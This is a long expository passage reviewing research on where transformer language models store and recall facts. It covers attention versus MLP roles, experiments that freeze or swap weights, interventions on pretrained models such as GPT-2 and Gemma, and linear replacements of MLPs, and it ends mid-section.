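In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the whole dataset with new random sequences after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, because the old sequences contain no information about the new ones, but it then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. Training had therefore left something reusable in the weights, even though the data had no pattern.

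### Putting an old MLP into a newer model

Nguyen and colleagues used their one-layer models to find out which part was reusable and which part held the sequences. They saved the weights just before switching datasets and again after another 40,000 steps on the new sequences, by which time the model had forgotten the old ones. They then replaced the final model's MLP weights with the earlier ones and tested it on the old sequences without further training. It predicted them with above-chance accuracy.

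The old MLP must therefore hold information about the old sequences, and the newer attention weights must deliver the context in a form that it can still partly use. The hybrid did better than chance, but a clean separation, with attention as a general-purpose reader and the MLP as a store, would have restored nearly all of the original accuracy. Attention presumably kept changing after the switch, so the old MLP no longer received quite the vectors it had learned to decode. Testing the opposite hybrid, with the old attention and the new MLP, would show whether the attention weights also held some of the old sequences.

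The attention patterns give some support to the idea of a reusable reader. In a model with 16 heads, most heads attended to the same positions in a sequence regardless of how much of it the model had processed. The MLP therefore receives similar information about the sequence at each step, which should make the sequence easier to recognise.

The MLP in the one-layer models has three layers, whereas a standard transformer's MLP has one layer of neurons between its two matrices. The extra depth suits the mechanism that Nguyen and colleagues propose, in which the MLP identifies the sequence and then looks up the next bit from that identity and the current position. The 12-layer models follow the GPT-2 design, but the researchers ran the component tests only on the one-layer models, so the results don't establish that a standard MLP would divide the work in the same way.

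### What the probes tested

Nguyen and colleagues also trained linear (logistic) classifiers to identify a sequence from either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs. At regular intervals during the model's training, they recorded these outputs at 25 positions in each of 1,000 new sequences, so guessing would score 0.1%. With attention outputs, the classifiers passed 80% accuracy early in the model's training and kept improving. With MLP outputs, accuracy levelled off well below 50% and later declined.

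The probes show that attention preserves enough information for a linear map to identify a sequence. They did not test whether a linear map could also predict the next bit. Recognising a context is much easier than predicting its next token, so success at recognition implies little about prediction.

A counting argument suggests that a linear read-out would fail. Every answer in this task is 0 or 1, so Cover's counting result applies. The model with 16 heads has 1,024 dimensions, so a linear read-out could fit only about 2,000 arbitrary bits if the points were fixed and in general position, and the dataset contains 10 million. This is only a rough guide because training can move the points. A probe for the next bit at the attention output would have tested the claim directly.

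The researchers suggest that the MLP scores low because it discards information about identity, as its output has to specialise in the next bit. This is plausible, since two sequences with the same next bit can share an output. But a layer that lost information without specialising would also score low, so the result supports the proposed division of labour only in combination with the MLP swap.

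In a further experiment, the researchers copied the model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on sequences the model had never seen. The better a probe could identify sequences from the attention outputs, the more accurate the copy became. We would expect this if good attention features make new sequences easier to store. But this is a correlation, and the probe's accuracy and the copy's accuracy both also rise with training time and model size. The copied MLP had already been trained too, so some of the improvement could come from its better starting point.

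When the researchers set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences. This confirms that the MLP needs information about the context, but any account of memorisation would predict the same. Varying the sizes of the components was more informative. With the model dimension held constant, making the MLP narrower than this dimension raised the loss substantially, while making it wider brought only small gains.

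Nguyen and colleagues also built a simplified model. A few attention heads compress the bits seen so far into a short vector, which the model compares with the keys of stored sequences. After the dataset changes, this model also recovers faster than it originally learned. In a version trained to retrieve the right sequence, accuracy remained comparable when the attention part stayed frozen after the change. But the simplified memory stores each sequence by adding it to a list, so it doesn't explain how gradient descent stores a sequence in an MLP.

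### Freezing weights at their random starting values

Researchers can also freeze a component, which leaves it in place but prevents it from learning. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared a standard transformer with three restricted versions. The first had frozen MLP weights. The second had frozen query and key matrices, which determine how much each position attends to others, while the rest of the attention layer could learn. The third, MixiT, used a fixed random matrix to mix positions the same way for every input.

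The memorisation task had 262,144 keys, each with one of 512 random values. Storing a value takes 9 bits.

| Model | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

(One passage in the paper swaps the figures of 1.13 and 2.25. The values here follow from the accuracies and the parameter counts.)

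Accuracy alone would exaggerate the importance of the MLP, because freezing it removes half of the trainable parameters, while freezing the queries and keys removes only 8%. Bits per parameter is a fairer measure, and the model with a frozen MLP still scores far lower than the others. The standard model had learned all the facts available, so its capacity may be higher than the measured 2.98 bits per parameter.

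The frozen MLP was still nonlinear. Its random neurons respond to combinations of features, and the trainable parts around it can use those responses, much as the hand-written constructions used random gates. The 19% therefore shows how much a network loses when its neurons can't adapt to the facts, not what a linear read-out would achieve.

Attention also contributed to storage. The standard model had about 66,000 more trainable parameters than the model with frozen queries and keys, and it stored about 81,000 more facts. That comes to 11 bits for each additional parameter, far above the average for any model in the table. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs work together, with trained queries and keys helping the rest of the network store facts better.

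MixiT was far ahead of the model with a frozen MLP on random facts, but the order reversed on tasks where the answer was in the context. One of these tasks listed up to 30 pairs of keys and values in the prompt and asked for the value of one key. The model with a frozen MLP got 100% right, the one with frozen queries and keys got 97%, and MixiT got only 11%. Looking up a key in the prompt requires attention weights that depend on the input, and MixiT's don't.

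Predicting real text uses both abilities. On Wikipedia articles, the average loss per token was 2.78 for the standard transformer, 3.07 for the version with frozen random query and key matrices, and 3.73 for MixiT. The version with frozen matrices can do this well because training still changes the vectors that pass through them, so the attention pattern can adapt.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar test on a pretrained language model. The researchers continued training Pythia 160m, a small open model, on text that repeated a particular sequence. In separate runs, they trained only the MLP weights, only the attention weights, or all the weights. When the sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention weights memorised an average of 40 tokens of it, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. When the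 sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither of the partly frozen models could memorise it.

The study concludes that MLP layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorisation, whereas the attention learned from ordinary text can largely be reused. The conclusion about attention agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' findings. The claim of strict necessity is too strong, because the MLPs contain 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads only 17%. The model that could change only its attention therefore had about half as many weights in which to store the new sequence, and a larger attention layer might have memorised it.

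### When the MLP learns the wrong answer

In some experiments, the feed-forward layer ends up predicting a generic word while attention finds the correct one. Chen, Bruna and Bietti studied this in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), using synthetic data in which the context and general word statistics favor different next tokens. In English, "the" often follows "to", but after "Anna gives a book to", "Bob" may be the better guess if the text has mentioned him. They found that feed-forward layers tend to learn common pairs such as "to the", while attention learns to use the context. Their analysis suggests that gradient noise is an important cause of this difference.

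Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) proved a version of this result in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*. Each of their sequences contains a trigger token followed by an answer, and ends with the same trigger. The next token is usually the answer again, but with probability α it is a generic noise token, which plays the role of "the". The best possible predictor gives the noise token a probability of α and the answer 1 − α.

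Their solution reaches this balance by adding two sets of logits. Let C be the number of times the answer follows the trigger in the context, and let λ be a weight that grows during training. Attention raises the logit of the answer by λC, and the feed-forward layer raises the logit of the noise token by λC + ln(α/(1 − α)). For α = 0.2 and λC = 10, the logits are:

| Token | From attention | From the feed-forward layer | Total |
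|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The noise token | 0 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A difference of 1.39 between the top two logits makes the answer four times as likely as the noise token, as required. The feed-forward layer alone would always predict the noise token, and attention alone would always predict the answer. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove that their training procedure reaches such a state after enough steps.

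The proof is limited evidence of how the division of labour arises, because Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang fix the form of the weight matrices in advance, and in this form the feed-forward layer can write only to the noise token. Gradient descent adjusts a single number, λ, and they estimate α with a simple count of the training data. When they trained all the matrices freely, several models still reached the best possible loss, but none of them could handle answers that had not appeared in training. The theorem also doesn't cover the nonlinear step of an MLP, because their feed-forward layer is a single matrix with no activation function.

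These findings are consistent with the experiments on random facts, because the answer is in a different place in each task. A random fact isn't in the prompt, so the weights have to store it, usually with the help of a nonlinear step. In the task with the noise token, the answer is in the prompt and attention can copy it. The feed-forward layer then only has to supply a default guess that depends mainly on the current token, which a linear map can store.

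### Two puzzles in which attention is nearly enough

Small models trained for interpretability puzzles give two more examples of tasks that need little or no help from an MLP. One model had a single layer, one attention head and an MLP with only 20 neurons. Its training data was mostly random tokens, with a fixed set of three-token sequences mixed in, and it had to predict the third token of each sequence from the first two.

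*Interpreting a Trigram Model*, a worklog by someone who attempted the puzzle, compares this model with one trained without an MLP. Accuracy on the sequences was 96.4% (267 correct predictions) with the MLP and 90.6% (251) without it. The worklog treats the difference as unimportant, but the counts imply 277 test cases, so the model with the MLP made 10 errors and the other made 26. That would be a considerable improvement for exact prediction if it held up, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the MLP also added parameters.

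The high score without an MLP makes sense given how the attention head works. In the original model, the head gave the previous token more than 20% of its attention exactly where the model went on to predict the third token correctly. It attended to the first token when the second was its partner and largely ignored it otherwise. The attention weight therefore acted as the AND gate, which is possible here because one of the two tokens is the current one. In the factorial experiment, learned attention could have done the same but didn't. Here the model also had to distinguish the set sequences from a background of random pairs, which may have pushed training towards this solution.

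In the other puzzle, the model reads a list of positive and negative numbers and reports at each step whether the running total is positive, negative or zero. Its attention head weighs all numbers so far equally, which gives their average. The average has the same sign as the total, so a linear read-out can already get many answers right. But when the average is close to zero, the read-out alone usually predicts "zero". Some MLP neurons detect a slightly positive average and others detect a slightly negative one, and they push the logits towards the right answer.

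The task doesn't require these neurons. Wilhelm, whose solution to the puzzle was judged the best, removed the MLP by hand and rewired the rest of the trained model so that it still got every case right. He also designed an attention-only circuit with 38 weights that had a lower loss than the original model.

A linear read-out with large enough weights can separate the three answers because they lie in order along a line. For example, let the logits be 100m for "positive", −100m for "negative" and a constant 2.5 for "zero", where m is the average. For a list of 20 whole numbers, the smallest nonzero average is 0.05 in size, which gives the right answer a logit of 5, above the 2.5 for "zero". When the average is exactly zero, "zero" has the highest logit, at 2.5 against 0 for the other two. No linear read-out can separate the answers in the crossed table, however large its weights.

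### What retraining can hide

The running-total model also shows that the effect of removing a part depends on whether the other parts change. If we delete the MLP and change nothing else, the model makes mistakes near zero, so the MLP was necessary in that model. If we then adjust the other weights, the mistakes disappear, so the task doesn't require an MLP. An experiment that retrains the remaining parts can support only the conclusion about the task.

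*Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) describes training transformers with the embeddings, the attention layers or the feed-forward layers frozen at random values, so that the other parts have to compensate. It calls a component essential if training that component alone, with everything else left random, still gives high performance. Passing this test shows that a component can take over the work of the others, but not that an ordinary model, with all its parts trained together, stores its facts there.

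Success without a component is also stronger evidence than failure. A single attention-only network that gets every case right proves that the task doesn't require an MLP. If a network falls short, it may have too few parameters, or training may have failed to find weights that would store the facts, as with the configuration that stopped at 504. In the factorial experiment, the large gap between networks with and without an MLP is good evidence that MLPs help gradient descent store random facts at that size. It is weaker evidence about how much the other parts could store with better training, especially since Dana and colleagues found that attention-only models did better on a similar task.

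To find out what an MLP does in a particular trained model, researchers have to change it while keeping the other weights fixed. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they put the old MLP back. The partial recovery they saw is informative because no other part of the model could adjust.

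## Interventions on pretrained language models

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" in two ways. Attention may copy "France" to the last position, where an MLP then turns it into "Paris". Alternatively, the MLPs at the position of "France" may add "Paris" and other information about France to the vector there, and attention then copies "Paris" to the last position. A linear read-out of the attention output would still favour "France" in the first case but can give "Paris" in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have changed vectors inside pretrained models and measured the effect on the prediction.

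### Country first, capital second

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tracked predictions from layer to layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final read-out to the residual stream after an earlier layer. The prompts gave one solved example, such as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. In most of the models tested (124 million to 176 billion parameters), "Poland" first became the top prediction at the last position. About two thirds of the way through the network, "Warsaw" abruptly replaced it, usually when an MLP added its output.

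In GPT-2 Medium, researchers saved the MLP output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". They then used it to replace the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 on a prompt that repeated the meaningless pattern "table mug free China". The model normally continues this pattern with "China". Although nothing in the prompt mentioned capitals, the replacement raised the typical rank of the right capital across countries from about 10th to about 3rd, and the right capital came first 21.3% of the time. Similar vectors put the capitalised form of a word first in 53.5% of cases and the past tense of a verb first in 7.8%.

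These rates are far from exact prediction, but they are informative because the inserted vector was the same for every country. If r is the residual stream and o is the inserted vector, then, leaving normalisation aside:

U(r + o) = Ur + Uo

Uo is a fixed list of scores, so it can raise the scores of capitals and lower those of countries, but it cannot favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. That preference has to come from r, or from the attention layers that still run after the insertion. The table uses invented logits to show how one fixed shift, +3 for capitals and −3 for countries, can give the right answer for both China and Poland.

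| Country in the stream | China | Beijing | Poland | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, before the shift | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| China, after the shift | 9 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Poland, before the shift | 3 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Poland, after the shift | 0 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

The shift works because Beijing is already the highest-scoring capital when the stream holds "China", so the late MLPs need only push the prediction towards capitals in general where the insertion succeeds. Failures may occur because the original MLPs added something specific to each country that a fixed vector lacks or, as Merullo and colleagues suggest, because GPT-2 Medium has only weak associations for countries that texts rarely mention. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the same procedure had smaller effects on capitals and past tenses.

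They found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. The geometry of a fixed shift offers a partial explanation. Adding the same vector o to two different subject vectors leaves them different, so they cannot both land exactly on the vector of a shared answer. That answer could still rank first for both subjects, though, so the geometry doesn't rule out a fixed shift for relations with shared answers.

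### Heads that do part of the mapping

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the components that carry information about the country to the last position. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and 225 prompts made from 15 countries and 15 wordings. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average over all the prompts, which removes the head's information about which country the prompt names, and measured the direct effect on the correct capital's logit.

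Two heads mattered most, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly they write its name into the last position (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). The layer-9 head also helps look up the capital. When Lv and colleagues multiplied a country's vector by this head's value and output matrices and decoded the result, some correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw embedding, before any MLP had acted on it, so for these countries a linear map is enough to get from name to capital.

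After layer 9, the country still has a higher probability than the capital. The order changes when the MLP in layer 10 adds its output, and Lv and colleagues take this as the moment of lookup. On its own, this output decodes to neither word, because it is nearly perpendicular to the output directions of both. To explain how it nevertheless changes the order, they fitted each MLP's output as a linear combination of its inputs:

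MLP output ≈ b + Σ (weight × head output) + weight × incoming stream

The vector b is a fixed offset. Within the plane spanned by the country's and the capital's output directions, the layer-10 offset points almost exactly from country to capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, compared with only 0.361 for the MLP's whole output. When Lv and colleagues replaced the MLPs' real outputs with the fitted ones, the right capital's average logit changed by only 0.07. They report values of 13.15 and 13.08 but don't make clear which belongs to which model.

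This fit weakens the case for a nonlinear lookup at the last position. A fixed offset can shift every prediction from countries towards capitals, but it cannot favour Paris for one prompt and Rome for another, and the test in the plane does not compare capitals with each other. The information that selects the capital would have to come from the residual stream, where the layer-9 head has already written some capitals. However, the fit covers prompts about only 15 countries, and a nonlinear function may look linear over such a narrow range.

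Favouring the capital over the country also doesn't guarantee that the model will predict the capital. After "The capital of France is", GPT-2 small tends to predict safe continuations such as "not", and its last layer pushes the prediction further towards frequent words. The researchers raised the average probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 25.93% by blocking attention to the first position in that layer and subtracting the last MLP's offset. Similarly, in the training experiments on "to the", feed-forward layers learned the generic word.

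### Filling in the subject first

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) places the MLPs' main contribution earlier. The study tested the largest GPT-2 model (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly with "Apple".

To find out when information reaches the last position, they stopped that position from attending to the subject across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the critical information about the subject.

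By then, the vector at the subject's last token contains much more information about the subject than its name. Geva and colleagues decoded this vector with the logit lens and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they decoded the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. They then set the output of either the MLPs or the attention layers to zero at this position, ten layers at a time, and found that the early MLPs were the main source of the added words.

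The added words are associations, and some are wrong. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's list includes "NFL" and "quarterback". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's list includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Finding related words at the subject's position is therefore weaker evidence than finding a stored fact.

Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer from the subject's vector in about 70% of the predictions. Many of these heads store mappings from subjects to attributes in their own matrices, as the layer-9 head in GPT-2 small does. Some of the storage is therefore in attention, even though their account attributes most of it to the early MLPs.

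### Why a linear read-out can follow

The two neurons used to solve the four-fact table can also act before attention, at the position of the second token instead of the last position of the prompt. Attention then copies their activations, n₁ and n₂, to the last position, where the read-out computes n₁ − 2n₂ for Y as before. Everything after the neurons is linear for fixed attention weights, but a linear read-out now works because the copied vector includes n₂, which depends on the combination of tokens.

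For a subject with many attributes, early MLPs can likewise build a vector with one block per relation, like those Ravfogel and colleagues stored in the embeddings, even when the subject's name spans several tokens. If an attention head copies only the block for its own relation, a linear read-out can then rank the answer first.

Cover's limit doesn't apply to these vectors, because the early MLPs can move each subject's vector to the side of the plane that matches its answer. If they do this for every subject, one plane can separate any number of subjects. But the early MLPs then have to store the facts, so their parameters limit how many they can store.

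The model must still select the right relation. In Geva and colleagues' results, the relation reaches the last position first, and there it can influence how much each head attends to the subject. This can break the tie between Paris and London for the two people whose places of birth and death are swapped. If the question "born in" sets a birthplace head's attention to 0.9 and a deathplace head's to 0.1, the right city's score is higher by 0.8. Here the nonlinear combination of subject and relation comes from the softmax.

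### When addition is enough

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of this selection happens by addition. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model, and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the read-out is approximately linear, they could compute how much each attention head adds to each candidate's score, and how much of that comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

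They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read "country of" and raise many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and combine the two effects.
- The MLPs at the last position raise many candidate countries without favouring the right one.

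Italy ranks highest because both the subject and the relation support it, as in the attention-only solution of Nichani and colleagues. Most of the contributions would not produce the right answer on their own. Subject heads often add attributes that are irrelevant to the relation. For example, they raise the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads barely respond to the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads with those from other prompts, performance did not fall on average.

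The MLP result agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found when they inserted a fixed shift. In both cases, a late MLP raises a whole category of answers, and something else identifies the member that belongs to the subject. But Chughtai and colleagues measured only the MLPs' direct effect on the logits at the last position, which they describe as part of the MLPs' function. Their account also relies on earlier MLPs to enrich the subject's representation.

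They illustrate addition with a classifier for multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if a number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 get a positive score. Neither circuit has to compute divisibility by 6, just as no head has to represent both that the answer is a country and that it is related to the Colosseum.

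Adding the contributions of the subject and the relation recalls a fact correctly only if exactly one token is both an attribute of the subject and a candidate for the relation, and the two contributions are similar in strength. If the subject adds 8 to Rome and 5 to Italy, the relation must favour Italy over Rome by more than 3 for the model to predict Italy. When two tokens qualify, as with a birthplace and a deathplace, addition can't reliably separate them. A model can then use attention weights that depend on the relation, and Chughtai and colleagues note that the attention of subject heads sometimes does.

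Their data can't show how often addition alone gives an exact prediction, because they wrote a small dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest logits. The correct answer did rank first most often. Incorrect attributes of the subject and incorrect candidates for the relation also ranked high, as one would expect if the model sums contributions.

Hernandez and colleagues asked in 2023 whether one map could decode a relation for every subject. If h(s) is the enriched vector of subject s, the map for a relation r has the form:

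answer vector ≈ Mᵣ h(s) + cᵣ

Merullo and colleagues' inserted vector is the special case in which Mᵣ leaves the stream unchanged. A general matrix can also send different subjects to the same answer. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) summarises the finding as evidence that such a map often approximates how models decode relations. A single map may not decode every relation, however. It would probably fail where the enriched vectors don't separate the answers by a plane, because another nonlinear step would then have to follow. The trained maps of Ravfogel and colleagues found the right token for just over half of the facts their models had learned, which is consistent with such failures. But a fitted map can also fail because it had too few examples, so a miss doesn't prove that the model uses a nonlinear step.

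### Dallas, Texas and Austin in a newer model

All these results come from models released between 2019 and 2023. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested the order of events in Gemma-3-4B-it, a more recent 34-layer chat model from Google. They used prompts that require two steps. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

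Part of the analysis used the Jacobian lens, which decodes a vector by estimating how a small change at that layer affects the output on average. It often detects words several layers before the logit lens does. At the last position, the state's name entered the lens's top five words at a median of layer 23, and the capital's name entered at a median of layer 27. The state came before the capital in 92% of the U.S. questions that the model answered correctly. Taken alone, these readings suggest that attention delivers "Texas" and later layers turn it into "Austin".

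To test this, they replaced Texas with California inside the vector h:

h′ = h − (h·d₁)d₁ + 4|h·d₁|d₂

The unit vectors d₁ and d₂ are the lens's directions for Texas and California. The edit removes h's component along d₁ and adds four times that amount along d₂. If the model uses this vector to find the capital, it should now answer "Sacramento". The table shows how often the edit produced the new capital at the best layer, including for similar questions about the capital of a city's country.

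| Edited position | State capitals | National capitals |
|---|---|---|
| City token | 92% | 98% |
| Last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

In the Dallas example, the edit at the last token did change the model's answer, but to "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city token, although the lens can also read the state at the last token. This is evidence against a lookup after retrieval, but it isn't conclusive, because the last token might encode the state along a second direction that the edit didn't change. The same study found that the lens's directions worked poorly for setting the output at the last token, except in the top layers.

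Copying the city token's whole vector between prompts about Dallas and Oakland changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the last token's whole vector changed it only from layer 25 onwards. The information that decides the answer therefore moves from the city token to the last token at around layer 25.

The results don't fully match Geva and colleagues' account either. Replacing only "Texas" at layer 21 changed the answer in 92% of pairs. If early MLPs had already written "Austin" at the city token as a separate attribute, the edit should have left it there for attention to fetch. The step from state to capital probably happens at or after layer 21, either in MLPs at the city token or in heads that convert states to capitals as they copy them. Alternatively, the Texas direction may overlap with the model's features for Austin, so that the edit changes both.

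For national capitals, editing the country worked in 98% of pairs. The edit would have had no effect if the model had used a memorised shortcut from city to capital that bypassed the country. Yet the readings would fit such a shortcut, as Zahedi and colleagues point out, because in 77% of these questions the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did.

One-step facts gave a similar but weaker result. Replacing one country with another along a single direction at the country token produced the new country's answer, such as "Tokyo" when Japan replaced France, in 73% of pairs at layer 20. Copying the whole vector from a prompt about the new country succeeded in 99%. When the single-direction edit failed, the model kept its original answer, so some information about the original country evidently remains outside that direction.

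These rates apply only to facts that the model already recalls. Gemma correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about state capitals and 30 of 51 about national capitals, and most of its errors were intermediate answers, such as "Florida" for the question about Tampa. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which adapts Geva and colleagues' methods to several model designs, likewise samples 100 facts that each model predicts correctly. Using only correctly predicted facts helps to trace how recall works but does little to explain why models fail on others.

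### Replacing MLPs with linear maps

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested how much an MLP's nonlinearity contributes to predictions on ordinary text. For one layer at a time, he recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens, fitted the best linear map (with an offset) from inputs to outputs, and replaced the MLP with this map. He then measured the resulting increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

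The increase in perplexity from replacing an MLP varied greatly between layers and models. It ranged from 1.6% to 12.3% across layers in GPT-2 Medium and was at most 3.7% in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first MLP raised perplexity by 513%. An early MLP that the model cannot do without would fit Geva and colleagues' account, but replacing the first MLP in GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by only 1.8%.

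Balogh then trained a simple classifier, or gate, to choose between the MLP and the linear map at each position. In GPT-2 Medium, the gates sent 25–56% of positions through the linear map, depending on the layer, and this increased perplexity by less than 1%. Each test gated one layer and left all the other MLPs in place, so the result shows that much of any single layer's nonlinearity is dispensable, but not that the model would work with half of its nonlinearity removed from every layer at once.

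The current token's identity barely predicts whether a position needs the MLP. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles, but in other articles only 31.5% of those he could check still did. The correlation between the two sets in how much tokens needed the MLP was 0.04. This is plausible if MLPs respond to combinations of tokens, because "Jordan" after "Michael" and "Jordan" after "Alexis" call for different outputs.

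Balogh goes further and describes the need as fully contextual, but his classifiers give only weak support for this. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. In the last layer, a classifier given only the context's contribution scored 0.605, and one given only the token scored 0.567. In the first layer he tested, both scored about 0.54. Context was slightly more informative in later layers, but neither source predicted the need well.

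He also permanently replaced several of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs with linear maps and retrained the rest of the model. With the MLPs in four middle layers replaced, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell 13.5% below the original model's, and he infers that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers had been harmful. But ordinary retraining with the same amount of computation and no replacement lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that could still mix the linear maps with the original MLPs did better than ordinary retraining, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. These results support using the nonlinearity selectively, but not the claim that these MLPs did harm.

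### What average perplexity can hide

A small rise in average perplexity can conceal the loss of many rare facts. Suppose a linear map lowers the probability of a fact's answer from 90% to 0.1%. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8. If nothing else changes, the effect on perplexity depends on how often such tokens occur:

| Share of tokens that answer a lost fact | Rise in perplexity |
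|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% |

A model could thus lose all the facts that account for one token in a thousand and still stay under a limit of 1%. Balogh's evaluation text contains at most 50,000 tokens, so a group of facts that accounts for one token in 10,000 would appear about five times, and most individual facts would not appear at all.

This is a real concern because the effect he measured was uneven. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP raised the loss by only 0.003 at the median position, but by at least 0.45 at the worst 5% of positions. A rise of 0.45 cuts the right token's probability by more than a third, which can easily change the top-ranked token. Those positions may include the ends of rare names, where the early MLPs fill in attributes, but they may also be hard for reasons unrelated to facts. Measuring a model's accuracy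 before and after the replacement, on facts it normally completes correctly, would directly test whether factual recall suffers. Recitation would be a stricter test, because one wrong token is enough to break a passage.

### Bypassing attention in late layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) used recitation to study attention in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, ranging from 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on 15,000 passages per family that the models had memorised from their training data. Each model was given the start of a passage and had to reproduce the next tokens exactly, 50 for GPT-Neo and 32 for Pythia.

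One intervention makes every position attend only to itself, in one block at a time. The heads' other matrices and the MLP stay in place, but no information can move between positions in that block. When this was done in an early block, the models lost both their memorised passages and their general abilities. In roughly the last quarter of the blocks of GPT-Neo-1.3B, it reduced verbatim recall considerably, while scores on reasoning and language benchmarks hardly changed. Late blocks in the other models showed the same pattern. Recall fell less in larger models, so bypassing attention in one late block weakens recitation without reliably stopping it.

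Part of the contrast comes from how the tests count errors. A small drop in accuracy per token keeps many passages from matching in full, whereas the score on a single-answer benchmark might fall by only a few points. Menta and colleagues also measured the share of matching tokens, which is less strict, but one wrong token still changes the context for every later token.

Menta and colleagues conclude that memorisation stems mainly from attention in the deeper blocks, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that recitation depends on the information this attention moves. Late attention could be fetching a continuation that early MLPs have prepared, as in Geva and colleagues' account, or supplying the context that late MLPs need to look up a continuation. It could also store some of the passage in its own matrices. Bypassing attention disrupts all three processes, and the paper's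 theorems don't distinguish them because they treat the MLP as a linear map plus an error term. A companion experiment could leave attention intact and replace the MLPs in the same blocks with linear maps, but Menta and colleagues leave the study of MLPs to future work.

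## Attempts to read a memorising layer neuron by neuron

Interventions can show which layers a fact passes through, but not how the weights in those layers store it. The designer of a hand-written network can explain every weight because they chose each one for a reason. Researchers studying a trained MLP have to work out an explanation from the finished network, and they usually start with single neurons.

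### What a neuron seems to store

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an MLP works as a key-value memory, in which a neuron's input direction is a key that matches certain contexts and its output direction is the value stored under that key. Later studies, which Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) review in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, found output directions that promote a small set of related tokens, as expected of such a memory.

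If every neuron were a clean entry, five steps would be enough to read it. Each of them can mislead.

1. Find the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. This misses whatever the neuron does at moderate activations, and the result depends on the texts searched.
2. Multiply its output direction by the read-out matrix to see which tokens it promotes. This captures only the direct effect on the logits. A neuron in an early layer may write something that only later layers can use.
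3. Measure how much it adds to the right answer's logit on a given prompt. A neuron that adds the same amount to every plausible answer scores well here without helping to choose between them.
4. Remove the neuron and see whether the answer changes. If other neurons supply enough of the same signal, the answer stays the same and the neuron looks irrelevant.
5. Repeat the test on other facts. This shows whether the neuron is specific to one fact, but only for the facts that someone thought to test.

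### Neurons that hold facts back

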